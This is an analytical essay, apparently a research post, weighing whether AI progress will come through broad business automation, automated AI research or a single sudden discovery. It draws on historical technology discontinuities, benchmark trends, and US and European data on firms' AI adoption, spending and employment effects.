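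Using AI at work also produces data directly. When a lawyer corrects an AI's draft contract, the correction is an example of what the model should have written. Cunningham and colleagues cite the economists Maryam Farboodi, Andrew Koh and Anchi Xia, who describe a loop that needs no new algorithms: AI raises economic growth, growth generates more data, and the data make AI more capable.

The strength of the data loop is hard to judge because there are hardly any estimates even of what laboratories spend on data. A record of what someone did at work often doesn't show whether it was a good idea. Firms may also refuse to let an AI company keep their contracts and customer files. Mowshowitz mentions data retention as one of the problems Anthropic had with its Fable models around the time its growth slowed. Simulated workplaces partly avoid this problem because they can use made-up invoices.

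### Coding agents belong to both accounts

Coding agents are among AI companies' leading products, and the same companies rely on them for their own research. Most other business software is of little use to AI researchers.

Commercial automation helps pay for the automation of AI research and supplies tools for it. For example, when a bank pays for an agent to update its payment system, the money helps fund the next model. If the bank complains about a mistake the agent made, the developer can build a practice task around that mistake. The bank and the researchers working on the next model can then both use the improved agent.

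The broad-automation and research-first accounts are hard to tell apart at this stage because both would predict rising sales of coding agents. Business customers already provide about half of OpenAI's revenue, and sales to them doubled in the third quarter, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (2026), a Chinese news report. Those sales show that firms will pay for AI at work, but some of these products are also speeding up AI research.

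Anthropic's plans also combine the two accounts. Mowshowitz interprets its filing to mean that its core business is using AI to build better AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Deutscher reports that the company believes its models will soon be able to speed up AI development "dramatically", and that it may require people to review some research tasks the models now perform automatically. The revenue that supports this plan comes largely from other companies that use the models for their own work.

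Serving customers and running experiments do compete for chips. If automated research became valuable enough, a laboratory might keep more of its chips, and its best models, for itself. Anthropic could afford to do this for a while. The $81.3 billion from its share sale and the $122 billion that Tully says it already held in cash and short-term investments would cover about two years of its commitments with no sales, leaving aside its other costs. During that time, its revenue could fall while its AI improved faster than ever.

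## Whether one discovery could produce a jump

The research loop and the commercial loop both improve AI in many small steps. A developer may have to build a new simulated office for each process a model needs to learn. New employees at an insurance company need nothing like that to learn the claims software in a few days and the firm's unwritten rules in a few months, and most of them could have learned a different job instead.

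On the single-discovery account, current AI lacks the ability to learn on the job. A language model learns a great deal during training, but it doesn't go on learning from its work as an employee does. If someone found out how to make a machine do this, or pick up a skill from a handful of examples, the machine could gain thousands of abilities at once. The same method would work for claims, payroll and contract law, so nobody would have to automate each process separately.

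### The case for a missing ingredient

Yudkowsky made a general version of this argument in the 2008 debate with Hanson. His post *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* defines an insight as knowledge that makes a range of problems easier to solve, as Newton's calculus did. It describes imaginary creatures that evolve the ability to add 5 to a number, and later a separate ability to add 6 to odd numbers. They keep evolving special cases until they can do nearly every sum they meet, but they never evolve general addition. Someone who understands addition can do all of these sums and any others. Yudkowsky thought that programmers with a comparable insight into intelligence might gain a sudden advantage over everyone else.

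*Foom & Doom 1*, by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025), applies the idea to language models. Byrnes believes that intelligence has a fairly simple core, that language models don't have it, and that developers make up for this with enormous amounts of computing power and engineering. His main evidence is the human brain. Its cortex consists of about 100 million similar units and, on Byrnes's view, runs more or less one learning algorithm for vision, language and movement. The design has to fit in a small genome, and it changed little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with this design invented farming, science and rockets. They can also learn to steer an unfamiliar robot by remote control within hours, without anyone first researching how.

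Byrnes guesses that a machine with the right algorithm could reach human level with about as much computing power as one gaming graphics card. Going from the first impressive results to superintelligence might then take zero to 30 person-years of research, and at most about two calendar years. The AI 2027 scenario assumes millions of person-years for the same stretch. AI wouldn't need to improve itself to make this jump, though self-improvement could make it even faster.

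Byrnes argues that even such a powerful method would be useless until shortly before it became superhuman, because it would have to compete with language models. They get much of their ability from imitating human writing, which quickly gives them a large share of what people already know. A method that had to work everything out for itself would look worthless beside them until it could do something they couldn't, and by then most of the research would be finished.

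The brain proves that some learning method can produce human abilities from far less data than a language model needs. It is much weaker evidence that a small group could find this method, or that the method would be of little use until it was nearly complete.

### Hanson's and Christiano's replies

Hanson objects that useful abilities come from many separate improvements. In a conversation recorded by Open Philanthropy (2016), Hanson compared intelligence to an economy. Google's advances in software gave it a large advantage in its own industry, but a small one relative to the world economy. Hanson expects an insight into one kind of thinking to be similarly limited. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson also argued that large systems tend to improve smoothly because they have so many parts. According to the post *How Different AGI Software*, the opposing view requires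 small teams that share little to produce innovations far more general, and far larger, than past software innovations.

Hanson and Byrnes also read the history of the brain differently. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson thinks research on human uniqueness points to several modest brain improvements, which made language and culture possible. If so, the brain is an example of small changes adding up.

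Christiano's objection would apply even if there were one missing ingredient, because rivals would try a weaker form of the idea early and put it to use. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, develops this reply in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*. Before anyone has an efficient version of the brain's algorithm, someone will probably have a version that needs a thousand times as much computing power. Large laboratories can supply that, and they could combine the new method with their language models. Greenblatt therefore expects someone to automate large parts of AI research on a huge cluster of chips more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card. Even a simple core could take a long time to develop. Greenblatt thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, but getting from that core to today's models took years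 of research.

Another commenter adds that evolution can only make changes that help immediately, so each part of the brain must have been useful when it appeared. A third replies that engineers developed the steam engine in stages that each worked, but someone who copies a modern engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. This is a good answer, but it applies only if researchers reach the new method by copying the brain.

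Byrnes doubts that laboratories could combine the two methods. A model trained by imitation learns to repeat a puzzling remark instead of asking what it means, as a person would, and Byrnes thinks repeating remarks this way would get in the way of understanding them. Greenblatt replies that developers only need to find some way to use human data, and that people learn by imitation too.

They also disagree about Go, a board game that AI learned to play better than any human. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned without studying human games, went from roughly the level of the thousandth-best player to above the best between the 15th and 40th hours of one training run. This resembles Byrnes's scenario, and a laboratory that watched only that run would have seen a leap. Greenblatt points out, however, that Go programs as a whole took many years to pass through the human range, and that earlier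 ones built on human games were not much worse than people.

Major new ideas in AI have not moved progress off its trend for long. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander (2026) lists modern deep learning around 2010, the Transformer in 2017, chatbot training in 2022 and step-by-step reasoning in 2024. Alexander expects laboratories to stay with language models as long as making them larger keeps working. If scaling stops working, he expects them to try the alternatives they already know of, and he thinks progress will probably continue from where it left off at about the same rate.

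These replies make a jump from nothing to superintelligence seem an unlikely default to me only if early versions of the new method have some value.

Greenblatt's argument depends on that, and nobody can check it before the method exists. The history of other technologies gives at least a rough idea of how often progress jumps.

### How often technologies have jumped

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020, for AI Impacts) reports on a search for sudden progress in 37 technological trends. The researchers extrapolated each past trend and calculated how many years of progress at the old rate a new development had delivered at once. They called a jump of at least ten years a discontinuity, and one of more than a hundred years a large discontinuity. Grace also judged whether each case was "robust", meaning clearly outside any plausible extension of the earlier trend.

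Ten events passed both tests. Another five were robust but smaller, and 48 more stood out only against trends too unclear to support a firm judgement. Four of the ten large ones show how different they were:

| Event | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Gun, First World War | Greatest height reached by a man-made object | about 1 mile | 25 miles |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Power relative to the same weight of TNT | about 2 | about 4,500 |
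| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Time to send a weapon from Moscow to New York | about 14 hours | about 24 minutes |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | about 30 kelvin | over 90 kelvin |

About a third of the trends in Grace's sample had at least one large, robust jump. That overstates how common jumps are, because the researchers chose many of the trends after someone suggested they might contain one. AI Impacts (2015) treats the frequency as a loose upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities* looked at 50 technologies and estimated that about four would show a large, robust jump on closer inspection. Even in Grace's sample, the average trend had a 0.1 percent chance of one in any year, or about 1 percent per decade. AI attracts far more money and talent than most of these technologies did, so its rate could be quite different.

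Jumps were also much more common in single features of a product, such as its size, than in measures closer to its overall value. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its holds, and it ran at a loss for years. The first transatlantic telegraph, in 1858, was much faster than ships for a short message, but it transmitted so slowly that a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by sea. A sudden gain in one ability of an AI system might likewise do little for its general usefulness.

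The atomic bomb is the best precedent for the single-discovery account. Over about a thousand years, explosives had become roughly four times as powerful for their weight. AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* puts the jump in 1945 at about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. Physicists had recently discovered fission, a far more concentrated source of energy, and a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material to work at all.

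But the discovery alone didn't produce a bomb. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, and much of the work went into making enough uranium and plutonium. The bomb also wasn't clearly cheaper than conventional explosives for the same effect. The bomb therefore shows that a new principle can produce an enormous jump in power when a government spends heavily on it. Byrnes's scenario requires a small group with very little equipment to produce a jump of that size, and requires intelligence to have an untapped source comparable to the atomic nucleus.

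The survey included two AI trends, one in chess and one in image recognition. Chess programs improved so smoothly that a result four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the image-recognition system that helped start the deep learning boom in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a short trend.

### How steady progress can look like a jump

Some of the jumps in Grace's survey happened when steady progress reached a threshold. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liners a few years later. Planes then became faster, but until 1919 none could cross the Atlantic without stopping. The first that did averaged about four times the liners' record speed, so the transatlantic speed record jumped in one day, although planes had been improving for sixteen years.

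Tests of AI can have thresholds too. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right with probability p completes the task with probability p¹⁰⁰. In the table, each new model makes about a third as many mistakes as the one before.

| Model | Mistakes per step | Score on 100-step tasks | Task length it completes half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 0.003% | 7 steps |
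| Second | 3% | 5% | 23 steps |
| Third | 1% | 37% | 69 steps |
| Fourth | 0.3% | 74% | 231 steps |
| Fifth | 0.1% | 90% | 693 steps |

The score in the third column stays near zero, rises steeply and then levels off. The length in the last column triples each time. Real models can notice and correct their mistakes, so their scores don't follow this formula exactly, but the same steady improvement can look sudden or smooth depending on the measure.

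Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a recent test, have risen very steeply. The test puts a model into unfamiliar games without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. This makes it more relevant than most tests to whether models lack the ability to learn from little experience. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and leading models scored under 1 percent. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent on the standard one, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes.

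The 30-point gap came from the setup around a single model, so much of a score can depend on things other than a new way of learning. Mowshowitz also reports that Claude Fable 5.2, from a rival company, scored 79 percent on the standard setup in the same month. If one secret discovery explained the rise, both companies must have had it. More likely, general improvements brought both models past the level the games require. Those improvements may include better learning methods, but if so, the methods arrived in successive versions of existing products, much as Christiano would expect.

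Byrnes could fairly reply that a game is short. A model can solve one by keeping track of what has happened so far, which is much easier than learning a profession over several months. High scores on ARC-AGI-3 weaken the claim that language models can't learn anything new from a few examples, but the models might still lack something needed for longer work.

### Smoother measures and the effect of reasoning models

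The Epoch Capabilities Index is less prone to sudden rises because it combines many tests, which models begin to pass at different times. Like the last column of the table, METR's measure is based on how long tasks take humans. It gives the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

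Reasoning models are the best recent candidate for a new idea that broke the trend. They write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and developers use reinforcement learning to train them to do this well. OpenAI released the first widely used one, o1, in September 2024. Progress sped up at around that time. Epoch AI found in late 2025 that the best scores on its index had risen almost twice as fast since the spring of 2024 as in the two years before, and METR's more recent data showed a doubling time of about four months.

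So progress sped up, but not in a single jump. The 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 took about eleven months, with o1 in between, and other companies soon had reasoning models of their own. A change in the growth rate can still matter a great deal. Over three years, task length grows about 35-fold if it doubles every seven months and about 500-fold if it doubles every four. In Grace's study of older technologies, fifteen trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Sometimes the jump was the start of faster growth.

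However, an index that rises smoothly could understate an important discovery, because it reflects only the abilities its tests measure. Few tests follow a model through months of work to see whether it gets better at the job. If someone found a way to make models learn like employees, the index might rise only modestly at first.

### The Riemann hypothesis

In 2025, Byrnes answered the objection that someone would already have found a better kind of AI by suggesting that finding one might just be hard. Nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis either, although there had long been a million-dollar prize for doing so.

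The proof that Alpöge released on November 20, 2026 supports Byrnes in one way. Mathematicians had failed for 167 years to find a proof that did exist, so a long failure to find a better learning algorithm is weak evidence that there isn't one.

But a language model helped find the proof, and Byrnes had expected such models to remain research tools in the same category as search engines. Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge, who guided the approach for much of the work, as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". If AI can contribute this much to one of the hardest problems in mathematics, it could plausibly also help find a missing ingredient in AI. Partly automated research would then produce the discovery, and the single-discovery and research-first accounts would merge. Byrnes considered this possibility and said it would make little difference to what happened afterwards.

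The proof was sudden, although Claude's improvement was gradual. The FrontierMath scores of successive models show that AI had been getting steadily closer to this level in the months before. A model that improves in steps will at some point become good enough to prove a given theorem. Because a hypothesis is either proved or unproved, with no score for partial progress, anyone watching only that theorem would see no change until the proof arrived.

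The proof also did not by itself help automate unrelated work such as payroll or boiler repair. It is a discovery made with AI, while the single-discovery account depends on a discovery about AI that improves many other abilities.

### What would count as a real jump

Grace defines a small discontinuity as ten years of progress at once. Anthropic's models gained 16 points on Epoch AI's index in a little over a year, so at that rate a small discontinuity would be a gain of roughly 140 points from one model to the next. That threshold is probably too strict for a field that moves this quickly. A single release that gained 30 points, or about two years of progress, would already be far larger than recent gains.

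To count as a jump from one discovery, a gain would have to appear in many unrelated abilities, including some the developer hadn't trained for, and on standard test setups. It would also have to come from the new method. It would be good evidence of this if rivals with similar chips and data couldn't match the gain, or if it disappeared when the developer removed the method. A rise that several companies achieve within a few months looks much more like shared progress.

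In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, Hanson suggests that outsiders could look for unusually large steps in machine learning by checking whether its citations are unusually concentrated on a few papers, since larger advances tend to attract more citations. This test would have worked better when laboratories published more of their methods, because much recent algorithmic progress is proprietary, as Greenblatt notes.

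A more direct test would be to give a model several dozen unfamiliar jobs, with the same manuals and feedback that a new employee gets, and record how its error rate changes over three months. If earlier models improved little with experience and a new one learns nearly all the jobs as quickly as a person, its developer has probably discovered what the earlier ones lacked. If each new model learns a few more of the jobs, or learns them somewhat faster, the ability to learn on the job is developing gradually, like AI's other abilities.

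## How far businesses have adopted AI

A new AI ability can change ordinary work only once firms use it. Estimates from 2026 of the share of businesses using AI range from about a quarter to nearly nine in ten, mostly because they count different things.

Most published adoption rates measure whether firms use AI or pay for it, while the broad-automation account is mainly about tasks that firms hand over to AI. An accounting firm with 30 staff uses AI if one of them drafts a letter with a free chatbot, and it pays for AI if it buys a subscription, even if nobody logs in. Depth of use is how much of the firm's work involves AI, which could be a few letters a month or every tax return. The firm has handed over a task if AI reconciles the bank statements and nobody on the staff does that any more.

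### Firms that use AI

The best source on businesses' use of AI is the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every two weeks. Its sample is about 1.2 million nonfarm businesses with employees. The bureau divides them into six groups and surveys each group every 12 weeks.

In September 2023 the US Census Bureau began asking businesses whether they had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". At first 3.7 percent said yes, and by late 2025 about 10 percent did (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). In November 2025 the bureau broadened the question to cover AI in "any of its business functions", so a florist who used AI only to write advertisements could now say yes. The later figures below come from the bureau's data as compiled in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a running table kept by the consultant Kent Applied.

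| Period | What the question asks about | Businesses that said yes |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | AI in producing goods or services | 3.7% |
| Late 2025 | AI in producing goods or services | about 10% |
| November 3–16, 2025 | AI in any business function | 17.3% |
| September 21 – October 4, 2026 | AI in any business function | 24.6% |
| October 5–18, 2026 | "Super Intelligence" in any business function | 24.2% |
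| October 19 – November 1, 2026 | "Super Intelligence" in any business function | 25.0% |

The almost sevenfold rise over three years in the table is not a reliable measure of growth in AI use, because the largest increase, from about 10 to 17.3 percent, came when the U.S. Census Bureau changed the survey question. The last results under the old wording and the first under the new are also weeks apart, because a government shutdown stopped the survey from October 1 to November 13, 2025, according to the bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology V6*.

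The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) shows why it is risky to estimate total AI use by multiplying the Census Bureau's old figures, which covered only use in production, by a constant. In Europe, about five times as many firms use AI for any purpose as use it in production. If that ratio held in the United States, the 7 percent of firms that used AI in production in early 2025 would imply that 34 percent used it for any purpose. When the bureau asked about any use late that year, the figure was 17 percent. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* reports that a Census economist had opposed changing the question because the bureau would lose the ability to track growth since 2023.

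The growth between the two changes of wording is easier to trust. It was 7.3 percentage points in 46 weeks, or about a third of a point per survey. Businesses predicted it fairly well. Around the start of 2026, they expected 22 percent to be using AI within six months, and the July figure was just under that.

Large firms are much more likely to use AI than small ones. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the six surveys up to early October and found that 40.7 percent of firms with 250 or more employees used AI, compared with 21 to 24 percent in every size group below 50. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) found no significant growth in AI use among firms with fewer than 20 employees between December 2025 and May 2026. Fewer than 20 percent of firms with four employees or fewer used AI in May,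 but Willison's average for them had reached 23.3 percent by October.

A few months of data can mislead. In September 2025, a chart from the investment firm Apollo appeared to show large companies giving up on AI, with their adoption rate falling from about 14 to 12 percent over the summer. But under the broader survey question, their adoption rate rose by about ten percentage points between February and October 2026.

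All these figures give a two-person café the same weight as a national supermarket chain. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) weight firms by their number of employees in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper based on extra questions the bureau asked that winter. The 18 percent of firms that used AI employed 32 percent of workers. The share of workers who used AI themselves may have been lower, since some firms might have used it in only one department. The bureau received about 117,000 responses, but only about 10 percent of the businesses that received the questions replied. If firms interested in AI were more likely to reply, the figures would be too high despite the large sample.

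### "Super Intelligence"

The survey's wording changed again on October 19, following an executive order of September 2026. It now asks whether a business used "Super Intelligence or SI", and notes that this was formerly called artificial intelligence or AI. An owner who uses a chatbot to tidy up emails may not consider it superintelligence, which would lower the reported adoption rate.

But the bureau replaced its examples at the same time. The old ones were mostly technical, such as natural language processing, while the new ones include marketing, customer service and pricing, which more people would recognise as things their business does. This could raise the figure and hide any effect of the new name.

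The total effect of the rewording seems small so far. Reported AI use was 0.4 percentage points lower in the first reworded survey than in the one before, a smaller dip than one in February, when the wording hadn't changed. A fairer comparison is with the survey 12 weeks earlier, because the same group of businesses should have received both. Measured that way, use rose 2.4 and 2.6 points in the first two reworded surveys, in line with the 2 to 3 points it had been gaining every 12 weeks. Random variation could easily hide an effect of about half a point.

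### Europe, and surveys of other people

The European Union's official survey of firms with at least ten employees covers eight specific AI technologies, such as speech recognition, and what firms use them for. The St. Louis Fed puts use in production at about 4 percent of EU firms, compared with about 7 percent in the United States in early 2025. Only Austria and Sweden exceeded the American rate. This is the closest like-for-like comparison, and it suggests that American firms were ahead, but not far ahead. The headline rates would have made Europe look far ahead, because the European rate covers AI use for any purpose, while the American rate then covered only use in production.

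Other surveys get much higher numbers by asking different people. In a Federal Reserve (2026) comparison for the end of 2025, reported by the technology news site TechInformed, about 18 percent of firms used AI by the Census count, but 41 percent of workers said they used generative AI for work, and a survey of executives implied that 78 percent of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted it. Some of these workers use AI that their firm has not formally adopted, so the person who fills in the Census form may not know about it.

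In a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, nearly nine in ten people said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one function. The survey covered 1,719 people in 97 countries, according to *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026). More than a third of the respondents worked for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue. Organisations that large have so many departments that it would be surprising if none of them used AI.

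### Firms that pay for it

Ramp, an American company that provides payment cards and bill payment to businesses, bases its index of AI adoption on customers' receipts and invoices, so the index doesn't depend on what managers know about their company's AI purchases. In September 2026, 55.9 percent of the more than 85,000 businesses in its sample paid for an AI product or service, up 12.1 percentage points from a year earlier.

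The share of firms paying for AI in Ramp's data is twice the estimated share of American firms using it. The main explanation is that Ramp's customers aren't typical. In *How Ramp data works*, Ramp acknowledges that most American firms are smaller than its usual customer, and that its customers grow faster and are more "tech-forward".

Even Ramp's small customers seem unusual among small businesses, since half of them pay for AI. JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses* found in bank data that the 2025 cohort took six months to reach a 10 percent adoption rate. That figure is older and covers very young firms, but the gap is large.

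Ramp's index also leaves out some AI use by its own customers, including free chatbots, employees' personal accounts and AI features inside other software. It therefore probably understates how many of Ramp's customers use AI, though it probably overstates how many American firms pay for it. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) lists several of these gaps, but its summary still describes "more than half of all businesses" as paying for AI, which is true only of businesses on Ramp.

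### How deeply firms use it

Among firms using AI in the Census data, 57 percent used it in three business functions or fewer. The most common function was sales and marketing, at 52 percent, followed by strategy and business development, and by IT. Production, distribution and sourcing were among the least common. Employees who used generative AI used it mostly for writing and editing.

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It reports that 69 percent of their firms actively used AI, but that the executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

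Spending on AI varies far more than use does. In Ramp's September data, the median firm that pays for AI spent $15.70 per employee per month, roughly the price of one basic subscription. The top 1 percent spent about $9,570, around 610 times as much. Based on figures in Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, the ratio was about 650 in June, so it fell only slightly while spending grew quickly at both levels.

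Large firms are more likely to use AI, but they spend less on it per employee. Among businesses that pay for AI, the median is $3 per employee a month at those with 100 or more employees and $23 at those with fewer than 25, according to a TechInformed article on Ramp's summer report. Bulk discounts may explain part of the gap, but the likelier reason is that a large firm can adopt AI while most of its staff never use it. The 40.7 percent figure for large firms is therefore much weaker evidence of widespread use than it seems.

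Spending is an imperfect measure of how deeply businesses have adopted AI because prices are falling. Between late September and late October, firms that track their AI usage through Ramp spent 9 percent more on tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, but got 37 percent more of them.

### Tasks handed over

Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) comes closest to measuring the change that the broad-automation account describes. In July 2026, Epoch AI surveyed 1,106 employed Americans about ten kinds of knowledge work. One in five said AI now did all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a colleague or contractor. The most common such task was data analysis, reported by 7.1 percent of respondents.

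A small amount of work has shifted from people to machines. AI did most or all of the work for 10 percent of people who design software, and for less than 7 percent of those doing each of the other nine tasks. Far more people used it for part of a task. Even in record-keeping, where use was lowest, 25 percent of workers used AI in some way.

In the Census data, two thirds of AI-using firms said that AI only helped their staff with tasks, so at most about a third had used it to replace any. Bonney and colleagues report that 71 percent of the firms that had replaced tasks had replaced only a small number. That leaves at most roughly 10 percent of AI-using firms, or about 2 percent of all firms, that had handed more than a few tasks over to AI by early 2026. The share has probably grown since, but it would have to grow many times over before most firms had automated much of their work.

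Anthropic's Economic Index classifies samples of what people ask its Claude models to do. Use counts as automated when someone gives Claude a task with little further input, and as augmented when the person works through the task with Claude, learns from it or has it check something. The index covers both the Claude.ai chat service and the API, which firms use to send Claude requests from their own software.

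In September 2025 Anthropic reported that 77 percent of business use through the API was automated, compared with about half on Claude.ai. Automated use still dominated API traffic that November, but Anthropic (2026) found that its share had fallen sharply by February 2026.

The automated share could have fallen because the mix of API traffic changed, even if businesses were delegating more work to AI. By February the coding agent Claude Code had become a large part of that traffic, and it splits each coding job into many small requests that the index labels separately.

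In June 2026 Anthropic compared its products by how much Claude decides for itself, on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher than the chat and Cowork products, and about two thirds of the difference came from people delegating more when doing the same kind of task. For example, the median conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, but only one human prompt in Claude Code. The June ratings can't extend the 2025 figures, but they suggest that people delegate more when a product makes it easy.

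Automated use in Anthropic's sense is also much less than full automation. It could include a firm sending Claude a one-line request and then having an employee rewrite the result. Drawing on its spending data, Ramp similarly concluded in a November 30 note that people still direct and supervise most of the AI use that businesses pay for.

### How much of it is coding

Computer and mathematical tasks, mostly coding, made up 46 percent of API traffic in November 2025, according to Anthropic (2026), and their share had grown further by February. One in ten requests was to fix software errors. The ten most common tasks' share of API traffic rose from 28 percent in August 2025 to 33 percent in February. Across Anthropic's products, computer and mathematical work was about 30 percent of use in the June report, although only 4 percent of American jobs are in those occupations.

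Use of Claude.ai became more varied between November and February, when the ten most common tasks fell from 24 to 19 percent of conversations. But much of that change came from coding moving to the API and from people asking about sport, shopping and home repairs. The API data shows better signs of broader business use. Office and administrative work grew by 3 percentage points in the three months to November, reaching 13 percent of traffic, and the share going to automated sales outreach at least doubled by February.

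This data covers only Anthropic's customers, and Anthropic is especially popular with programmers. The index also includes only API traffic sent directly to Anthropic, so it excludes firms that buy Claude from a cloud provider. A rival with more customers in retail or government might see much less coding. Still, Anthropic received 60.5 percent of the token spending that Ramp tracked in one week of October 2026, so its customers account for a good deal of heavy business use, at least among firms like those Ramp tracks.

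### Which account fits

On the broad-automation account, AI should spread through many industries and then take over more of the work in each. It is already spreading. In Ramp's September data, 43 percent of construction firms, 33 percent of hotels and restaurants, and 80 percent of firms in the information sector, which includes software and publishing, paid for AI. There is much less sign that it is taking over more of the work. Most firms use AI for a few functions, and few have handed over many tasks. Adoption could well look like this early in broad automation, but it could also look like this if AI remains a useful office tool and never takes over much more work.

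The research-first account predicts heavy use of AI in software and AI laboratories, and light use elsewhere until much later. The large share of coding in API traffic and the gap between the top 1 percent of spenders and everyone else both fit this prediction. But coding is well paid and easy for a computer to check, so the broad-automation account also predicts that firms would automate it early. Surveys of firms are a poor test of the research-first account, because a laboratory that automated all its research would still count in the Census survey as one business that uses AI, the same as a café that writes its menu with a chatbot.

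The single-discovery account does not firmly predict how adoption will go before the discovery, but it implies that firms should start handing over many unrelated tasks to AI within a short time afterwards. The Census figures show no such shift. They have risen in small steps, apart from the jump the bureau itself caused.

The data therefore fit the broad-automation account on how widely AI has spread, but the research-first account on where people use it most. The broad-automation account will look considerably stronger if office work keeps gaining on coding in business traffic and the median firm's spending starts to catch up with that of the top 1 percent of firms.

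## Why wide use has changed output and jobs so little

Hardly any firms report that AI has changed how many people they employ or how much each person produces. On the broad-automation account, both should eventually change a great deal. How soon that happens depends on what has prevented larger changes so far.

### What firms report

Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives in four countries between November 2025 and January 2026. More than 90 percent said AI had not affected employment at their firm in the past three years, and 89 percent said it had not affected productivity, measured as sales per employee. Over the next three years, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent on average and cut employment by 0.7 percent, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. American executives expected AI to raise productivity by 2.25 percent. American employees,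 who answered the same questions, expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5 percent.

Even the American executives forecast a gain of less than one percentage point a year. Transformative AI, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues define it, would add at least two. But the executives answered before most of 2026's progress in AI, so their forecast may be out of date.

Sales per employee can also miss real gains. Suppose AI lets every accountant in a town prepare twice as many tax returns, and competition halves the price. Each firm's sales per employee stay the same, although its customers are better off.

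Tabarrok reports that 2.3 percent of firms using AI told the US Census Bureau in its winter 2025–26 supplement that AI had raised their total employment over the previous six months, while 2.0 percent said it had lowered employment and 95.7 percent saw no change. Weighting firms by size gives essentially the same result. Two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI, 2.8 percent had reported an increase and 2.6 percent a decrease. The share reporting any effect fell while AI improved, perhaps because the firms that adopted it later use it less.

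Among firms where AI had taken over some of employees' tasks, the share saying it had taken over "a large number" rose from 2.4 to 7.1 percent over the same two years.

### Entry-level jobs

Totals for all workers could hide losses among new ones, because a firm that needs fewer people often stops hiring before it dismisses anyone. The Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen looked for such losses in American payroll records. They counted a job as exposed if AI could do many of its tasks. Since firms began using AI widely, employment of early-career workers in the most exposed jobs had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed work, according to Fortune (2025). If employment in less exposed work had grown by 5 percent, for example, the actual fall in the most exposed jobs would be about 9 percent.

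Other studies have found smaller effects. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at Anthropic, measured occupations' exposure to AI by what people use Claude for. TechInformed reports that they found no systematic rise in unemployment in the most exposed occupations since the release of ChatGPT, and only tentative evidence of slower hiring at ages 22 to 25. McCrory repeated the analysis with newer data in July 2026 and still found no relative rise in unemployment, according to Fortune (2026). In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers to official records for *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). They found no effect on pay or hours in any of 11 exposed occupations, and could rule out effects larger than about 1 percent. Their data end in 2024, before coding agents became common.

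These results conflict less than they seem to. Official statistics classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who never gets a first job in programming does not count as an unemployed programmer. Hiring of young programmers could therefore fall noticeably without raising the unemployment rate for programmers.

It is harder to show that AI caused the fall, because interest rates also rose sharply in 2022 and technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, found that every company his team examined that had blamed AI for layoffs was also under financial pressure. AI has probably reduced entry-level hiring in a few occupations, but it is still unclear by how much.

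Employment can also stay steady because cheaper work attracts more customers. Narayanan cites translators, whose numbers have stayed roughly stable although AI could translate nearly as well as people almost a decade ago. But extra demand can't be the main reason for the survey results. If firms were using AI to do much more work with the same staff, their output would have risen, and most executives saw no such rise.

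### More code, but not many more products

Many programmers use AI heavily, so its effects should be easiest to see in software. Anthropic says Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes, which colleagues usually check before accepting) per developer doubled. The share of changes that the firm later reversed did not rise, which is some evidence that quality held up. But developers told to double their output might split their work into smaller changes, and the firm could keep a change that nobody needed.

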